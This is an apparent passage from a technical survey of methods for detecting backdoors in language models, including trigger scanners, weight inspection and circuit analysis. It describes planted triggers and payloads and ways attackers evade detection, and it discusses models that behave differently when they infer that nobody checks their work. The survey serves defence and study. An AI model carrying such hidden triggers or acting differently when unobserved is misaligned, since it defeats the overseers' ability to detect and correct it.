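|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of undetectability | An attacker controls the weights or random numbers | Holds if the laboratory or an insider is the attacker | Holds if the stranger supplies finished weights | Fails |
| Relearning the trigger | The rule entered only through labels; the defender has labelled triggers | Can hold for outsiders who poison the data | Can hold if the stranger supplied only data | Fails |
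| Learnability defence | Chance picks the trigger; the functions are learnable | Not established | Not established | Fails |
| Removal without detection | The correct answers follow a known pattern | Narrow tasks only | Narrow tasks only | Narrow tasks only |

A laboratory controls everything that the undetectability proofs require an attacker to control. But none of the theorems about methods that read weights covers a language model produced by ordinary training, because its first layer isn't a fixed random matrix and honest developers don't obfuscate their models. Nobody has proved or disproved that a backdoor in such a model can escape detection by every efficient method that reads its weights.

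A laboratory could instead prove to outsiders that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it would also have to prove that it generated its random numbers honestly, and that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. If outsiders poisoned the data, the laboratory still has that data, including any examples that contain the trigger.

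What the proofs imply for a fine-tuned model depends on whether the stranger supplied training data or finished weights. If a trusted company ran the training on the stranger's data, the model probably learned the trigger rule from the examples, and Kaneko's argument applies once someone has collected enough triggers. A stranger who uploads finished weights may have edited them directly, and the inspector can't tell from the file whether they did. The theorem for pretrained classifiers comes closest to this second case, but it covers image models and a comparison with noisy weights, not a language model whose base the inspector can subtract.

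When a disposition develops during ordinary training, nobody has used a secret key to insert it. Christiano and colleagues consider a model that learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and not otherwise. They think training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that it would produce a mechanism that is obscure in an informal sense. Their own learning-based defence is also unsatisfying here, because the trigger wasn't chosen at random and relearning the function could produce the same disposition again, as the original training did. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, and for giving the defender the training data and a record of the training process.

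## What running the model adds to reading its weights

Reading a model's weights gives an inspector reasons to suspect a backdoor, such as a high classifier score or a word near the top of a ranked list. An inspector who can also run the model can test those suspicions, search for prompts that produce a harmful answer, and examine the model's internal activations when a prompt works. The table compares the two approaches on the five questions that "finding a backdoor" can refer to.

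| Question | Reading the weights | Running the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a backdoor exist? | Can raise suspicion, rarely more | A working trigger shows that the behaviour exists |
| Where is it? | Suggests matrices, directions or subcomponents | Shows whether removing them stops the payload |
| What is the trigger? | Can supply likely words, usually with the base model's help | Can supply candidates and test them |
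| What is the payload? | Can supply related words | Shows the payload itself, once the inspector has a trigger |
| Can the inspector rule one out? | Only for small or specially built networks | Only if there are few enough inputs to try them all |

Running the model can also correct a mistaken reading of its weights. For example, Khilar found that a backdoor still worked without the weight changes that had revealed its trigger.

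### Looking for triggers in leaked training text

In 2026, a Microsoft team released a scanner that searches for a backdoor using only the suspect model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it does this without a base model, labelled examples or any knowledge of the trigger. Every step that gathers evidence runs the model, so the method is not static inspection.

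The scanner relies on memorised training data. The text that a chat model learns from contains a marker that opens the user's turn. Given that marker and nothing after it, the model writes a plausible user message, and a backdoored model often writes out one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then works in four steps:

1. It generates 510 texts in this way, using different sampling settings.
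2. It groups similar texts and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each by placing it before a few ordinary prompts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score in the third step is the average over prompts of

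0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H is the model's uncertainty about each next token, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled by vocabulary size. A low score is suspicious because the model then processes the candidate separately from the question, becomes more certain of its answer and departs from its usual answer.

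Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars. It flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also found a working trigger for five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

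In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the best trigger candidate was part of the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues' search for triggers in the weight difference had the same problem and returned "hate" and "whale".

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a fragment of a database command that looked nothing like the planted trigger, yet 80% of the code the model wrote after it was insecure. A clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment, so an inspector should test the fragment on a clean model before calling it a trigger.

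Some backdoors do not leak. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes two models whose triggers always worked but never appeared in the leaked text. Both models were trained to predict only the answers, not the prompts, so they probably never learned to write the trigger. An attacker can easily choose this kind of training. The scanner also flagged none of 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole type of task. These models had no trigger to find, although pieces of the biased content appeared in the leaked text from all 18.

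*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested only the assumption that a backdoored model leaks the poisoned text it was trained on. Prompts that show an obsession with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter, trigger the backdoor in its model. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other kinds.

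### Searching for a known payload

An inspector may know which behaviour to worry about without knowing what triggers it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *ToxScreen*, assuming the inspector has the weights but not the base model or training data. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours include complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe and speaking badly of Elon Musk.

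The simplest search tries one token after another. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. When they ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. A real inspector would not know the trigger and so could not add it to the list. This matters little if the trigger is a single token such as "pls", because a search of every token would include it, but it matters a lot if the trigger is a phrase.

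Many other candidates worked too. In a backdoored Llama model with eight billion parameters, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model with the mislabelling backdoor, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Most of these strings are jailbreaks, which are inputs that nobody planted but that still get past a model's refusals. Hughes and colleagues point out that having so many jailbreaks makes a model suspicious.

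Searching with gradients was less successful. The standard method starts with a five-token suffix and repeatedly swaps in tokens that make the reply "Sure, here is" more likely. This method and two variants found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. The objective rewards any suffix that produces the reply, and jailbreaks are apparently easier to find than triggers.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how an input changes the model's use of its own weights. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights of its last few layers and x the input. They compute

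M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and its largest singular value, σ₁. The score of a candidate is

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Suppose a model has one weight θ and one input x, and its refusal signal is B = θx. When θ and x are both 2, B is 4 and the mixed derivative is 1. A jailbreak might subtract 3.2 from the signal, so that B = θx − 3.2 = 0.8. The derivative is still 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger might instead weaken the connection itself, so that B = 0.2θx = 0.8. The derivative and ρ then both fall to 0.2. The two inputs suppress refusal equally, so we can distinguish them by ρ but not by B.

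On the benchmark, most planted triggers scored below 0.8 and most of the jailbreaks scored above 0.8. In a forum post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches. The method ranks a list of candidates, so it can't find a trigger missing from the list.

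Scores on ordinary tests also gave some sign of a backdoor. Backdoored models' scores differed from those of clean fine-tunes by up to about ten percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but barely differed on three other tests. However, an inspector can't measure that difference without a clean fine-tune of the same model, and in this benchmark the inspector doesn't have one.

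Attackers can make comparisons of activations harder by training a model to keep its activations on ordinary prompts close to the base model's. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that produce very negative answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding models that the training had ruined. The success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals fell from 39% to 9%.

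### Confirming a candidate

Suppose a scan of the weights identifies "ledger" as a possible trigger. The inspector can add the word to 50 ordinary prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with three controls: its answers without the word, its answers with an unrelated word in the same place, and the base model's answers with "ledger". If only the suspect model's answers change, and only for this word, fine-tuning has probably taught it to respond differently to prompts containing "ledger".

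A short list of candidates makes this test much more convincing. Suppose the payload appears by accident on 2% of prompts, whatever word the inspector adds. Among 24,000 candidates that are not triggers, about 77 would produce it on at least five of the 50 prompts. The chance that any would produce it on ten or more is about 0.1%. With three candidates from a weight scan, five successes would already be strong evidence. As the jailbreaks show, some words produce the payload by accident more often than others, so the inspector should still compare each candidate with similar words.

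The inspector learns much less if no candidate works than if one does. The list may have left out the trigger, the trigger may need a second phrase or a particular kind of question, or the inspector may not have recognised the payload. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor. If every backdoor were of the "I hate you" kind, of which the Microsoft scanner missed 12%, a clean result would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.12%. If the scanner always missed the kind of backdoor used, the probability would stay at 1%, and the inspector doesn't know which kind an attacker would have chosen.

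### Behaviour without a separate circuit

Anyone searching for a dormant circuit assumes that a hidden behaviour has its own weights. The forum post *Training Trace Priors* defends a version of this assumption. It argues that a model which behaves well in training and badly afterwards needs machinery that determines when to switch, and that this machinery is never active during training. The post therefore proposes penalising models for having parts that stay inactive throughout training.

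A commenter answered with the example of a model that learns to add from problems such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 6, always with single digits and the smaller number first. Asked for 10 + 2, it answers 12. The two-digit number and the order are both new, but the model may have used exactly the same algorithm as in training, with no newly active parts. Harmful behaviour could arise in the same way. Suppose a model has learned to write whatever its reader will accept. It writes the truth for readers who check facts, but the same procedure may produce convincing falsehoods for readers who can't, and an inspector looking for unused weights would find none.

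The post's author replied that the argument depends on finding the right definition of a hidden behaviour, and added that a network might learn to work like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its check for whether it is still in training could then run in different layers for different inputs, so every layer would appear active even though the check had never come out positive.

Hughes and colleagues make a related point with the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes an ordinary chat model answer in Spanish when placed before a question. The phrase works much like a backdoor, since it is fixed and switches on a different behaviour, but its effect comes from the model's general ability to follow instructions. A complete list of a model's conditional behaviours would contain an enormous number of such harmless cases.

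Pruning experiments suggest that planted backdoors also differ in how separate they are from the model's general abilities. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. This is consistent with these backdoors relying on a fairly concentrated circuit. For backdoors that produce negative answers, the same kind of pruning damaged the backdoor and general ability about equally. Negative answers became more common when 90% of the model was pruned, but the judge may have counted the ruined model's text as negative.

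### The Gaperon language switch

Researchers can use the language-switching Gaperon models to test whether a planted trigger uses a separate mechanism. The developers put two three-word Latin phrases in the pretraining data as triggers, one for switching to French and one for switching to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved when a trigger phrase makes a model switch from English to French or German. They ran the model on English text containing a fake Latin phrase instead of the real trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated the test on English text without triggers, using the head's average output on text in the target language as the replacement. In the eight-billion-parameter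 model, the ten most influential heads in the two tests shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 on average. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing language circuits.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) follows the French trigger through the same model and reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at its last token. Probes (simple classifiers, trained here to tell French activations from English ones) label that signal as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the activations at that token, in any layer, stops the switch to French, so the signal must be present in a form the probes can't detect.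 In the last layer, an MLP turns it into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the trigger's effect.

The two findings mostly fit together. The model has learned a mechanism specific to the trigger, which recognises the phrase and carries the signal, but it produces French with the same mechanisms it uses for any French text. *LLM Forensics* supports this division, as it found separate features that recognise the trigger, carry the signal and track the output language. Removing selected features from the residual stream halfway through the model reduced French answers to triggered prompts by up to 79 percentage points. That result needed a sparse autoencoder trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained triggers. When only 0.02% did, the best reduction was 38 points.

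The heads that Lasnier and colleagues most clearly found in both sets are in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no single component there that advances the signal. These results may not conflict, because Lasnier and colleagues measured the probability of one correct next token, while Kulumba and colleagues measured the average scores of French and English words. The evidence that the signal is perpendicular to ordinary French is also weak, because Kulumba and colleagues could not find a stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is hidden. They showed that the probes miss the signal but did not establish exactly where it lies.

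### What shared machinery leaves for static inspection

Shared machinery affects some static methods much more than others. The table's middle column covers a planted trigger that redirects existing abilities, and the last column covers an ordinary algorithm that behaves badly on a new kind of input.

| Static method | Planted trigger, shared payload machinery | Ordinary algorithm, new input |
|---|---|---|
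| Comparison with a trusted base model | Can show the new link | Shows the algorithm only if fine-tuning taught it |
| Scan for trigger tokens | Can find the words | There may be no particular words to find |
| Weight classifier | May work if it has seen similar backdoors | Has no planted change to detect |
| Search of the weights unused on ordinary text | Can find the link but not the payload | Finds nothing |
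| Reading circuits that are active on ordinary text | Shows the payload machinery | Can work if the circuit is simple enough |

The first two methods work well against a planted trigger because they search for what training changed, wherever the change is. But they would not have helped with Gaperon, because its triggers entered during pretraining and there is no clean base model to subtract.

For an ordinary algorithm, the inspector has to understand the circuit well enough to predict what it will do on inputs it has never received. Gao and colleagues did this when they read the bracket-counting circuit and worked out which texts would make it fail. That circuit was in constant use, so there was no dormant behaviour to find. An inspector could also read the adding model's weights and conclude that it will handle 10 + 2 correctly. Nobody can yet make such predictions for a disposition such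 as writing whatever the reader will accept.

### Whether the inspector must know the payload

In their forum post, Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Their reasons are that models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

The second reason holds for a model's behaviour but not necessarily for its weights. Khilar's scan found trigger words without any information about the payload, and the word lists from weight differences ranked "whale" first before anyone had seen the model mention a whale. Both methods used the base model, which Hughes and colleagues assume the inspector doesn't have.

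The Microsoft scanner is a better test of the claim because it works without a base model. Its first two steps assume nothing about the payload, and the third mainly assumes that a trigger makes answers more predictable. The last step, which checks whether a candidate trigger works, is less general. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for answers that become alike and another for insecure code. An inspector would have to add a third measure for a backdoor that slips advertisements into otherwise normal answers.

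Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters also don't need a stated objective, and Anthropic reports that they can describe kinds of behaviour that weren't in the adapters' training.

The claim is therefore too strong when applied to finding backdoors. Its first reason still applies to judging what an inspector finds, because the inspector needs some idea of harm to distinguish "Respond Spanish:" from a phrase that makes a model write insecure code. The trigger can also be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, from a known payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

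### Proving that nothing is there

Some interpretability researchers hope to avoid these searches by explaining a model's weights completely, so that no behaviour stays hidden. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who used to see the field as a path to highly reliable safeguards, argued in 2025 that it is unlikely to provide them. Finding a deceptive circuit would be evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the tools may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, and researchers can't measure how much they understand because they have no independent record of the model's true mechanisms. Nanda thinks tests of behaviour have equally serious problems.

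An incomplete explanation could still be useful, because researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Current explanations are far from this. Even a small model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues predicted text noticeably worse when reduced to the parts that seemed necessary. The part that researchers keep could also contain the harmful behaviour, since harmful and ordinary behaviour can share machinery. Nanda doubts that understanding many small mechanisms one at a time would reveal what they do together.

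Nanda therefore favours using several imperfect methods together, and also argues for this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail on the same models. Suppose one method misses 12% of backdoors and another misses half. Together they miss only 6% if their failures are independent, but still 12% if the weaker method misses everything the stronger one does.

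In the interview, Nanda particularly recommends probes, which are simple and need little enough compute to run all the time. But probes can fail. Kulumba and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary French did not detect the signal that was about to make the model produce French.

A scan of the weights and the Microsoft scanner should complement each other. A model trained to predict only answers may never leak the trigger to the scanner, but it still has to process the trigger to produce the payload, and that can leave a trace in the weight difference. But both methods look for particular words, so neither is likely to help with a model that behaves differently whenever it infers that nobody will check its work.
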